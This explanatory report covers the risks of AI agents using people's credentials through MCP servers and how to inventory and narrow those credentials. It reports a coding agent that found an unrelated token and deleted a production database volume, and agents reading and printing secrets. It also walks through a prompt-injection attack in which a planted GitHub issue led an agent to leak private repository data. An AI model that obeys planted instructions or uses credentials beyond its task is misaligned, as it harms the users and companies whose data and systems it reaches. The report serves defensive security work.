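# AI agents that use people's credentials: the risks of connecting them to MCP servers and online services, and how to issue a credential for each task

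## Agents, tools and the credentials that connect them

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. The model itself only produces text, so it needs tools to search a mailbox, query a database or change a file. Most systems that are useful to an agent require a credential, which can be a password, a key, a token or anything else the system accepts as proof that a caller may act. The credential an agent uses often belongs to a person.

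Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for messages between an AI application and the programs that offer it tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, popularised it in November 2024, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls it the de facto standard in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). The software kits for building on MCP get more than 400 million downloads a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated builds inflate this figure, so it is a poor guide to the number of users. Anthropic also lists over 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory.

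GitHub is a site where programmers keep code in projects called repositories and discuss bugs and requests in threads called issues. If a user asks a coding agent connected to GitHub to summarize the open issues in one repository, the agent needs read access to that repository only. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) use the same case in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* and find that two read-only tools are enough.

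### The path of one request

The user types the request into an application, which the MCP documents call the host. The user has normally signed in to it, and that sign-in is the first credential. The application passes the request to the model together with descriptions of the available tools. If another company runs the model, the application sends that company a second credential, typically a key or the user's subscription login, which determines who pays for the computation. Neither credential gives access to anything on GitHub.

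The model answers with a structured request that names the repository and a tool for listing issues. The application passes this request to its MCP client, the component that connects to an MCP server, and the client turns it into an MCP message. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host runs a separate client for each server and keeps the full conversation, so each server receives only the information the host selects. In the sample call that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with its July release, the message body contains a tool name ("search") and an argument ("otters"), but no credential. When a web connection needs a token, the client sends it in a separate header. The model can therefore use a credential without receiving its text, although an agent that can also read files may find the same token elsewhere on the machine.

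The next step depends on where the MCP server runs. A local MCP server is a program on the user's own machine. The client launches it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes. Normally nobody signs in at this step, because the client started the server. The server still needs a credential for the service behind it, which it reads from its environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. GitHub's local server takes a personal access token this way, which a user creates so that software can act as that user. GitHub warns that some applications, including Windsurf, require the token in plain text in a configuration file. The server presents the token to GitHub, and GitHub responds as it would to the user.

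Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* defines a remote MCP server as one that runs on the service's own infrastructure. The client reaches it over the web. Other companies can also host remote servers, which then need a separate credential for the service behind them. A local server typically has one client, but a remote server has many, so it must identify whom each request is made for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) therefore requires the client to send its access token with every web request, not just the first. However, MCP leaves authorization optional, so this rule applies only to those who adopt it, and the NSA reports that many MCP implementations have no authentication at all.

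GitHub offers both a local and a remote server. When it released the remote one for general use, GitHub (2025) promoted a browser sign-in with short-lived, automatically renewed tokens as safer than personal access tokens. But the remote server also accepts personal access tokens, and GitHub explains how to put one in the request header. A user who moves from the local server to the remote one may keep using the same long-lived token.

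The issues then return along the same path, and their text joins the user's request in the model's context, which is the text the model works from. If the repository is public, strangers may have written some of the issues.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

When a system receives a credential, authentication is the check on who is making the request, and authorization is the grant of access to that party. Saltzer and Schroeder define both terms in the glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), along with "principal", the entity to which a system grants authorizations and hence "the unit of accountability". When an agent presents a person's token, the service authenticates the person and applies that person's permissions. Its log will also show the person's name unless something else marks the request as the agent's.

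Most of these tokens are also bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one can use it until it expires or someone revokes it.

Four kinds of credential are common in agent set-ups. In the comparison, a scope is the label on a token that specifies which kinds of operation it permits, and an audience is the one service the token was issued for and the only one that should accept it. The entries for API keys and service accounts describe common practice, which some services don't follow.

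| Kind | Whom it identifies | What it permits | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Usually an account, a project or an application | Whatever the service attaches to the key, often everything the account can do | Often until someone deletes it | The account's owner deletes or replaces the key |
| Personal access token | The user who created it | What that user may do, within the token's scopes or permissions | Until a chosen date, or indefinitely | The user deletes it, an administrator revokes it, or the user loses access |
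| OAuth access and refresh tokens | The user and the application that the user approved | Operations within the token's scopes, at its audience | Access token: often minutes or hours. Refresh token: longer | The user or an administrator withdraws the grant |
| Service account | A program | The roles that an administrator assigns | The account lasts until someone removes it; its keys and tokens vary | An administrator disables the account or deletes its keys |

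An API key is a string that a program sends to a service's programming interface (the API) to show which account or project is calling. It is the simplest of the four to set up, because setup only requires copying the string into a setting. The key often doesn't identify which person or task prompted a call.

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a token can never do more than its owner can, and that the owner can restrict it further. The older of the two kinds, the "classic" token, offers only broad scopes and reaches every repository its owner can. A "fine-grained" token covers a single user's or organisation's resources, can be limited to chosen repositories, and carries specific permissions, such as reading code without changing it. It always includes read access to every public repository. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens but says some tasks still require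 a classic one, such as covering several organisations with one token or contributing to a public repository of which the token's owner is not a member.

Either kind can become a static credential, one that stays valid for months or until someone revokes it, regardless of the agent's current task. GitHub permits fine-grained tokens with no expiry date unless an organisation's policy forbids them. It removes personal access tokens that have gone unused for a year, but this doesn't affect a token that an agent uses every day.

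OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, replaces the copied string with a recorded permission, called a grant. The user signs in at an authorization server, usually in a browser, and approves a request from a named application. The application never handles the password. It receives an access token to send with its requests and sometimes a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without another sign-in. Withdrawing the grant should stop further renewals, though some services keep accepting an access token they have already issued until it expires. Each service decides whether to keep token lifetimes short. The NSA points out that some drafts of the core MCP specification recommend expiry and rotation but don't require them.

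A service account is an account that an administrator creates for a program, with its own keys or tokens. Strictly speaking, it is an identity rather than a credential. It survives a staff member's departure and keeps the program's actions separate from anyone's personal record, but it can accumulate far more access than any single job requires. The nearest equivalent on GitHub is the GitHub App, which GitHub recommends for long-lived integrations or access on behalf of an organisation.

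### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper gives the standard answer to how much a credential should permit. One of its eight design principles is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error, which can reach only what the program can reach. Investigators also have fewer programs to audit after a privilege is misused if fewer programs held it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and a designer who breaks one should at least have examined the consequences carefully.

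In practice, software often holds far more permissions than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which found 99.8% of them over-privileged. Those figures concern conventional software, which does much the same thing every day. A general-purpose agent may summarise issues in the morning and repair code in the afternoon, so a fixed set of permissions broad enough for all its work will be too broad for almost every task.

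### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Excess permission would matter less if an agent followed only its user's instructions. In a prompt injection, the agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Security writers often call this "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from a "direct" form, in which the user's own input makes the model misbehave. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, counts both forms. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the typical course of an indirect injection: a user sets a legitimate task, the agent consults an outside source, and an attacker has planted an instruction in that source. The attacker need not be present when the agent reads it.

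Prompt injection works because an application puts its developer's instructions and other people's data into one stretch of natural language, with no reliable way to keep them apart, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains. SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no equivalent separation because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks a complete fix may never come, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The worst outcome depends on which tools the model can use. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to assume that an attacker could do as much harm as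 if they had direct access to those tools.

It is harder to tell how often this happens outside the laboratory. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks from language-model applications, for the third year running, but that it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if most attackers had not yet bothered to try it.

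The underlying failure is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, SYSX, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

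The compiler was allowed to write in that directory, but not for this purpose. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its customer and its own licence, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority. Hardy found the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could not reject every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere, and a check for the billing file's name would have missed the other sensitive files beside it. The engineers added a way for a program to select one of two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer with no right to the billing file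 would not have had a capability for it, and so could not have passed one to the compiler.

An agent with a borrowed token resembles the compiler but is more exposed, because it may take direction from anything it reads, while the compiler took a file name only in the place meant for file names. According to ITPro, the NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

Suppose a stranger opens an issue in the repository from the running example, with a line telling AI assistants to copy a file from the user's private projects into a public comment. The stranger cannot read those projects, but the agent can if it holds a classic token with access to private repositories. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an attack much like this one. If the agent instead had a fine-grained token that allowed only reading in that one repository, it might still follow the instruction, but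 GitHub would deny it access to the private file. However, the user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires it to write code to the repository, and the narrow token does not allow that.

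## Finding the credentials an agent can reach, and why they belong to people

The user in the GitHub example could create a second token for the build fix and limit its write access to that one repository. But it is easier to create one token that covers both jobs and any later ones, and leave it in place.

### Why people lend an agent their own credential

Agents use people's credentials largely because it is convenient. A user can create a personal access token from a settings page in about a minute, without asking anyone. It works at once, because the user generally wants the agent to see the same projects and documents they do. A separate account for the agent starts with no access, and on most company systems only an administrator can create one. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes an employee who made a personal API token because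 the official MCP connection lacked the access they wanted.

Setup guides encourage the habit. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that quickstarts for popular MCP servers put API keys directly in the configuration file, either as a setting or as part of the command that starts the server. The examples for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, contain a full connection string, which includes the username and password. GitHub also documents a browser sign-in, so an Infosecurity Magazine article by an author from the identity company OneLogin overstates the case when it calls plaintext keys the default in every MCP setup guide. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, blames the sample servers released with the protocol. The GitHub sample took classic tokens, and the PostgreSQL sample took a plain username and password. The official examples have since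 improved, but by then thousands of developers had built servers on the old pattern. Skverer's explanation is plausible, although the habit also exists outside MCP. Oliveira and Fiser report in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* that they had already found it in their earlier research for Trend Micro on how software teams handle secrets.

Many services do not support OAuth, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), so MCP tools that connect to them ask for a long-lived API key. Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, connects to other products through plugins, and Okta's *Threat Research* found that three in four of these plugins accept a long-lived API key. Some accept a username and password, which rules out multifactor authentication for that account. Okta sells identity products, and its figure covers only what the plugins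 accept, so some of them may also offer a safer method.

Using a person's credential has advantages. An agent that holds the user's GitHub token cannot open a project that is closed to the user. A shared service account doesn't have this limit. If five employees use one agent whose account can read every department's files, each of them can ask for files they couldn't open themselves, and the agent becomes a confused deputy. A personal token also normally stops working when its owner leaves and an administrator closes the account, and there is no extra account to review. For an agent that drafts replies in one employee's mailbox, that employee's credential may well be the right choice. The weakness is that a person can have much more access than the task needs. If a developer can delete a production database, an agent using their credential can delete it too, even if its task is only to count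 rows.

### What three companies counted

Astrix, Hush Security and GitGuardian have each published figures on credentials in MCP set-ups. All three sell credential security, so they have an interest in alarming numbers. They also measured different things.

For an October 2025 Astrix survey, Skverer used a language model to read the README files of 5,205 public GitHub repositories for MCP servers. About 88% of the servers required a credential. About 53% of all servers relied on a static one, meaning an API key or an access token, and 8.5% used OAuth. Another 26.4% mentioned credentials whose type the model could not identify. Among servers with a known credential type, roughly 86% used static credentials.

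About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages probably rest on around 3,700 servers, fewer than the headline suggests. The sample also leans towards popular projects, because Skverer sorted the search results by the number of stars users had given them. A README shows which credentials a server accepts, not which ones its users supply, so the survey would class a server as static even if someone gave it a fine-grained token that expires in 30 days. MCP has also grown a great deal since the survey.

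Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* describes Hush Security's September 2026 analysis of about 82,000 configuration files that people had filled in, taken from public repositories. Hush found the secret itself in 12% of the credential slots, the places in a file where a credential belongs. The other slots held things like a reference to an environment variable or a secret manager, a placeholder, or nothing. The 12% therefore measures careless storage. A slot that only refers to an environment variable can still lead to a token that never expires.

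Hush's figures on breadth and expiry are more relevant to static credentials. Of the secrets written into the files, 24% were of types that by design give broad access and do not expire. Of the credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of the credentials with a known expiry policy, 80% did not expire by default. The last two percentages exclude credentials Hush could not classify, and there may be many of these, since 55% of the secrets had no format that identified the vendor.

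Hush did not try any of the credentials, so some may already have stopped working. It treats its counts as lower bounds because GitHub's search skips copied projects and limits the results of each query. People who publish their configuration files may be more careless than most, which would make the 12% higher than the rate for configuration files in general. However, GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored and only 5.6% of the public ones, so private files could contain credentials more often.

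The figure of 24,000 secrets in MCP configuration files comes from GitGuardian's annual report, which covers material that people uploaded to public GitHub during 2025. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in these files, of which 2,117, or 8.8%, worked when it detected them. The report's summary attributes the secrets to "MCP servers", but GitGuardian counted secrets in configuration files. The share that worked is probably an underestimate, because GitGuardian cannot test many types of secret. The MCP files account for less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian found on public GitHub that year.

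A thief could do only fairly modest damage with many of the working secrets. About a third were keys for three web-search and scraping services, Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave, according to the web summary of GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026). A thief can use such a key to run up a bill. Another 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings, which can let a thief read or change a company's data.

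None of these counts shows how many of the credentials belong to people. The nearest evidence comes from Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through software packages in November 2025 and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian examined the secrets taken from 6,943 machines and found at least 3,760 that still worked. GitHub tokens were the largest group, with 581 personal access tokens, 386 OAuth tokens and 104 fine-grained tokens. The 581 are presumably classic tokens, since GitGuardian lists fine-grained ones separately, and would outnumber the narrower fine-grained tokens by more than five to one. But 59% of the machines were automated build servers, so the data doesn't describe only developers' laptops.

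### Configuration files

An inventory has to list every credential an agent can reach, including those nobody meant it to have. At the company PocketOS, an agent found and used a token that nobody had given it. The simplest rule is to list everything that a program running under the user's account could use. Each entry should give the credential's location, owner, service, permissions, expiry date and date of last use, but never the secret itself. A person should do the searching, because anything the agent reads becomes part of the model's context.

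The first place to look is the AI application's configuration files, because users paste keys there during setup. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, uses a file called `claude_desktop_config.json`. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, stores the sign-in session and settings for the user's own MCP servers in `.claude.json` in the user's home folder, and settings for a project's servers in `.mcp.json` in the project folder. Claude Code also keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, so a recently deleted key may still be in one of them. Local MCP servers normally run with the user's permissions, so each one can read these files and find the keys meant for the others.

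The next place to look is files named `.env`, where developers keep a project's settings and passwords. Oliveira and Fiser gathered the source code of 19,402 MCP servers. In 9,294 of them, or 48%, they found a recommendation to store secrets in a `.env` file.

Credentials can also end up in a file without the user typing them into it. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic, the first such answer creates `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Claude Code saves the approved command there, including any password it contains. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives the example of a command that fetches a list of issues and includes an access token. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the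 security firm Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub in November 2026, and that 1,122 of them held at least one secret.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the program tells Git, the system that tracks versions of code, to ignore the file, so people must have created and uploaded the exposed copies by hand. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian disagrees. The company checked about 3,000 cases and found every secret in a rule of exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. It also counted 31,088 different credentials that had reached GitHub in this file since January 2025, of which 5,343 worked when it detected them. The monthly number fell by 92% between April and October 2026, and GitGuardian does not know why. The dispute matters little for an inventory, because the file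 is on the developer's machine whether or not anyone uploads it.

### Environment variables

When one program starts another, the new program receives a copy of the first one's environment variables unless the first supplies a different set. A developer who sets a database password as an environment variable in a terminal and then starts an agent there has usually given the agent that password. The commands the agent runs can also inherit it, and so can a local MCP server, though some clients pass a server only a few basic variables and the ones named in its configuration.

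That filter helps less than it appears to. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, ran thirteen experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Under all three, one process could read the environment variables, including API keys, of another process belonging to the same user. The experiments did not specifically test MCP servers, but a local server normally runs as the same user, so the result should apply there too. They were run in containers, which are isolated environments for running software, and some operating systems may make this harder. To keep a secret from a local server reliably, the user would have to run the server under a different account or in its own container.

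When an agent starts a sub-agent to handle part of a job, the sub-agent gets no less authority than its parent. In all 45 test runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. The runs tested file access, but they give no reason to expect a sub-agent to have fewer credentials.

When a command prints an environment variable, the model receives its text, because the application adds the command's output to the context and sends it to the company that runs the model. Li and colleagues asked each agent to read a secret from the environment. Codex CLI printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code in four of five, while Gemini CLI masked it every time. All three used the same model, and nothing in Gemini CLI's program enforced the masking. The model masked the secret without being forced to, and might not do so with a different prompt. Five runs per agent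 are too few to give a reliable rate.

Udinmwen reported in November 2026 that the network-security company NordLayer had observed a coding agent reading a project's entire `.env` file in ten separate sessions during ordinary work. By doing so, the agent sent the file's contents, including live passwords, to the model's provider. When the file was later missing, the agent read out all the environment variables instead, so removing a file is not enough if the same secrets, or others, remain in the environment. This is one case from a company that sells monitoring tools, and it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

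The inventory therefore needs the full list of environment variables, including those that no configuration file mentions. The user should make the list in the same terminal window that starts the agent, since a program opened from a desktop icon may receive a different set. The command `python3 -c "import os; print(*sorted(os.environ), sep='\n')"` prints the variables' names without their values. The user should look more closely at variables whose names contain KEY, TOKEN, SECRET, PASSWORD or URL.

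### Command-line logins and browser sessions

Many developers sign in once to a command-line tool, which then stays signed in. GitHub's tool, `gh`, keeps its token in the system keychain, the operating system's encrypted store for passwords. Oliveira and Fiser rightly praise this, because a thief who copies the user's files does not get the token in readable form. But the keychain offers little protection against an agent that can run commands, because the agent can call `gh` and act as the user without seeing the token, or print the token with `gh auth token`. A search for secrets in files would miss this login, so the user has to check each installed tool. For GitHub, `gh auth status` shows the account and usually the token's scopes. Cloud providers' tools, package managers and SSH, the standard way to sign in to a remote server, need the same check.

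Browsers also hold credentials. When a user signs in to a website, the site stores a cookie in the browser, and anyone who presents that cookie gets the user's session. An agent that works in the user's everyday browser profile can therefore use every site where the user is signed in. These sessions usually have no scopes, so the agent can do nearly anything the user could do on the site, although some sites ask for the password again before a sensitive change. The user should find out which profile the agent uses and list the accounts signed in there. The list will be short if the agent has a separate profile with no saved sign-ins.

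### Source code and its history

Coding agents read source code, and developers often leave credentials there. Git keeps earlier versions of every file, so a secret can remain after someone deletes it from the current one. Hush looked at up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 configurations that held credentials. In 243 configurations, a secret was gone from the latest version but remained in an older one. An agent with access to the repository can read those versions with a single command.

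Scanning programs find many such secrets but not all. Of the 1,122 settings files in which Apiiro found a secret, the scanners gitleaks and TruffleHog flagged 564 and 643 respectively, and both missed the same 215. Scanners look for recognisable formats, as Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains, so they can miss a password typed into a command if it is an ordinary word. Apiiro also found secrets in saved chat transcripts, agents' memory files and the handover notes that agents write. A person should read those files even if a scan finds nothing.

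A secret is usually stored in more than one place. On the machines that Shai-Hulud 2 infected, each working secret appeared in an average of about eight places. Even if the owner deleted all of them, anyone who had already copied the secret could still use it, so the owner has to replace it at the service and cancel the old one. Many owners don't do this. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

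### Connected accounts and the finished inventory

Some credentials are stored off the machine. When a user connects a calendar or mailbox to an AI application through OAuth, the application's maker often keeps the OAuth tokens on its own servers, and other outside vendors may also hold grants. To find these, the user has to check both the list of connections in the AI application and the list of authorised applications in each service's security settings. Many services also list personal access tokens in those settings, with their permissions, expiry dates and last use, which can reveal tokens that the earlier steps missed.

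The inventory below is for an invented developer, Dana, on 5 December 2026. Dana should deal with the payment key first, because it can move money and nobody knows who else has it. GitHub appears twice, so if Dana replaced only the token in the configuration file with a fine-grained one, the agent could still reach every repository through the command-line login.

| Where Dana found it | Owner | Service | Permissions | Expires | Last used |
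|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server entry in `.claude.json` | Dana | GitHub, classic token | Read and write every repository Dana can | Never | Today |
| Saved command in `.claude/settings.local.json` | Dana | GitLab, personal access token | Everything Dana can do through the API | 1 March 2027 | 14 August 2026 |
| Environment variable `DATABASE_URL` | Dana's team, shared login | Customer database | Read and change all tables | Never | Yesterday |
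| `gh` login in the system keychain | Dana | GitHub, OAuth token | Read and write every repository Dana can | When Dana or an administrator revokes it | Today |
| Cloud provider's command-line login | Dana | Company cloud account | Start and delete servers, read stored files | Eight hours after sign-in | Today |
| Everyday browser profile | Dana | Work email | Read, send and delete messages | After 14 days or at sign-out | Today |
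| Old version of a file in Git | Unknown, perhaps a former colleague | Payment service, API key | View payments and issue refunds | Never | Unknown |
| Connection in the AI application | Dana | Calendar, OAuth grant | Read and change events | When Dana withdraws the grant | 20 November 2026 |

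## Working out what a borrowed credential exposes

Dana's inventory shows what each credential permits, but it doesn't combine the permissions. Parkinson and colleagues call the total an agent's effective authority. It includes every operation the agent can cause on any resource, directly or through a credential or MCP server it can reach. The total doesn't depend on the task, so an agent that only summarises issues still has the authority to change code if its token allows it.

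### Adding up the authority

In the running example, the user gives the agent a classic GitHub token with the `repo` scope, which covers both public and private repositories. According to Parkinson and colleagues, this token lets the agent use about 40 tools on the GitHub MCP server, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. The user in their worked example has 48 private repositories and works on two public ones. Forty tools in 50 repositories make about 2,000 combinations of an operation and a resource, about 800 of which can change something. These figures are approximate because some tools don't act on a single repository. The agent needs two of these combinations to summarise the open issues in one repository.

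The same method works for a whole inventory of credentials. For each one, the user writes down which operations the service would accept and on which resources. This has to come from the service's settings or documentation, because a token's name and original purpose don't limit what it can do. The user then adds whatever the agent can do through MCP servers that hold their own credentials. If a credential gives access to a place where people store other credentials, the user includes those too, counting any duplicates once.

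Suppose Dana asks an agent that can run commands on Dana's machine to summarize the issues in the repository whose history contains the old payment key. If the key still works, the agent's effective authority includes issuing refunds. Until Dana's cloud login expires, it also includes deleting the company's cloud servers. The classic GitHub token and the `gh` login reach the same repositories, so having both gives the agent no more access than having one.

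The tools that the AI application displays are the limit of what an agent can do only if it cannot get at the token itself. An agent that can read the configuration file and run commands can send its own requests to GitHub, and then the limit is whatever the token permits. The user can exclude anything the service would refuse despite the token, such as a change to a branch that needs a second person's approval. Deletions that the token permits still count even if the user has told the agent not to delete anything, because the service doesn't enforce that instruction.

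Even a careful estimate of what a credential exposes may be too low. Parkinson and colleagues treat how to count all of it as an open research question, because tools can contain undeclared credentials, MCP servers can keep tokens, and a confused deputy can add its own authority to the agent's.

### A simple measure of exposure

A list of 2,000 combinations is hard to compare with another list, and it leaves out how long the agent holds each permission. A simple measure of exposure includes both:

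exposure = the sum, over all resources, of operation weight × hours valid

Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. The order follows how platforms such as GitHub already rank permissions, but the specific numbers are a choice. A credential that allows both reading and writing has a combined weight of 4.

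A token that can read and write 50 repositories for 90 days (2,160 hours) has an exposure of 50 × 4 × 2,160, or 432,000, where 4 is the combined weight of read and write access. If it could also administer them, the combined weight would be 13 and the exposure would be 1,404,000.

| Arrangement | Repositories | Weight | Hours valid | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write everywhere for 90 days | 50 | 4 | 2,160 | 432,000 |
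| Read everywhere for 90 days | 50 | 1 | 2,160 | 108,000 |
| Read and write in one repository for 90 days | 1 | 4 | 2,160 | 8,640 |
| Read one repository for 90 days | 1 | 1 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| Read and write everywhere for eight hours | 50 | 4 | 8 | 1,600 |

Every hour that a token is valid counts toward the total, even when the agent is idle, because another program or a thief could use the token then. A token with no expiry date has no finite total, so the user has to choose a period and apply it to every arrangement in the comparison. A per-task credential is valid for less time, which lowers the total much further.

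The measure ranks arrangements but doesn't estimate loss, so an exposure of 432,000 doesn't mean 50 times the expected damage of one of 8,640. Reading a private customer list counts the same as reading a public manual, because Parkinson and colleagues deliberately leave confidentiality out of the weights and deal with it elsewhere in their model. They also note that a disclosure can take seconds, so limiting exposure doesn't cap the harm.

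In the last two rows of the table, the eight-hour token scores lower than the 90-day one, yet it would allow far more damage if the agent went wrong within those eight hours. The measure is most useful for choosing between credentials that would all allow the agent to complete the task. Irreversible operations need a separate check, and Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding them or requiring approval for each use.

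### Instructions planted in content

The attack on GitHub users described earlier was a demonstration by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how they set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal projects. They connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's official MCP server. Then, acting as the attacker, they opened an issue in the public repository, which anyone with a GitHub account could have done.

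The issue looked like a friendly suggestion. According to Willison's comment on *GitHub MCP Exploited*, it contained a complaint that the project's author was not widely recognised and a proposal to read the README files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author. Acting as the user, the researchers then asked the model, Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent followed the planted issue and copied material from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change to a project) in the public repository. Anyone could then read the user's salary, plan to move to South America and private project names.

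By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each use of a tool, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even without that setting, confirmation may not help much. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

The researchers controlled both sides of the attack and reported no success rate, so they showed only that such a leak was possible with a leading model of the time. But real attackers have tried similar things. In 2026, after noticing injection attempts in public repositories, Microsoft found a related weakness in a GitHub workflow that runs Claude Code. Anthropic has since fixed it.

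The agent was vulnerable because it had a combination of abilities that the programmer Willison (2025) describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data this way. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by reading the private data and sending it out. The GitHub server's code was not faulty, and Invariant Labs says GitHub could not have solved the problem by patching the server.

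GitHub's server by itself gave an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel for sending data out. More often, a user combines these by connecting tools from different makers, none of whom can see the whole set. A mailbox tool brings in untrusted content, because anyone can email the user. The outside channel is the hardest to rule out, since a request for a web page or an image can carry stolen text in its address. Willison says vendors have usually fixed attacks that exploit this combination in their own products by closing that channel, but they can't do this for a set of tools chosen by the user.

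The user can go through the list of effective authority and mark each entry that reads private data, reads text from strangers or sends something out. If all three appear, the user can remove one. The exposure measure would not capture the danger of this combination, because it gives each permission the same weight whatever else the agent holds. In the fuller model that Parkinson and colleagues propose, the penalty for extra permissions rises by half when a session has one of the three properties and triples when it has two. The system does not allow a session to have all three.

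In the running example, a fine-grained token that could only read the Pacman repository would have kept the agent from reading the private files, but it would also have blocked the pull request. Invariant Labs prefers a rule, enforced by software it sells, that limits an agent to one repository per session. It argues that token permissions are often too rigid for an agent's varied work. That's a fair complaint, but its rule would also hinder a job that spans two repositories.

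Even with the narrow token, the planted text could have led the agent to give the user a false summary. With the write access needed for a build fix, the planted text could have led the agent to damage the game's code. A narrow token also helps little when work on a single repository combines all three ingredients, as it might if a private project accepts bug reports from customers and the agent can browse the web.

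Two narrow tokens used in the same conversation can also expose as much as one broad token. Suppose an agent reads a private repository with one token, gives it up, and later in the same conversation gets one that can write to a public repository. The private text is still in the model's context, so an instruction planted in the public repository could get the agent to publish that text. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count a session as exposed to private data until the application discards the context, even after the permission has ended. Starting a new conversation for each task gives some of the same protection, if the agent has no memory file that carries the text across.

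### The agent's own mistake

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, one of its coding agents was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. No attacker was involved. PocketOS's founder gave the first account, and the company that hosted its database gave another a few days later.

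According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The agent looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete production storage, which held customers' live data. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

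Crane then asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane presents this as a confession, but a model generates such an explanation after the fact, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Crane also says the agent broke safety rules in its instructions. The rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive Git commands, so it did not strictly cover a request to a hosting company, although its purpose was clear. The rule was also only text in the model's context, so Railway's systems could not enforce it.

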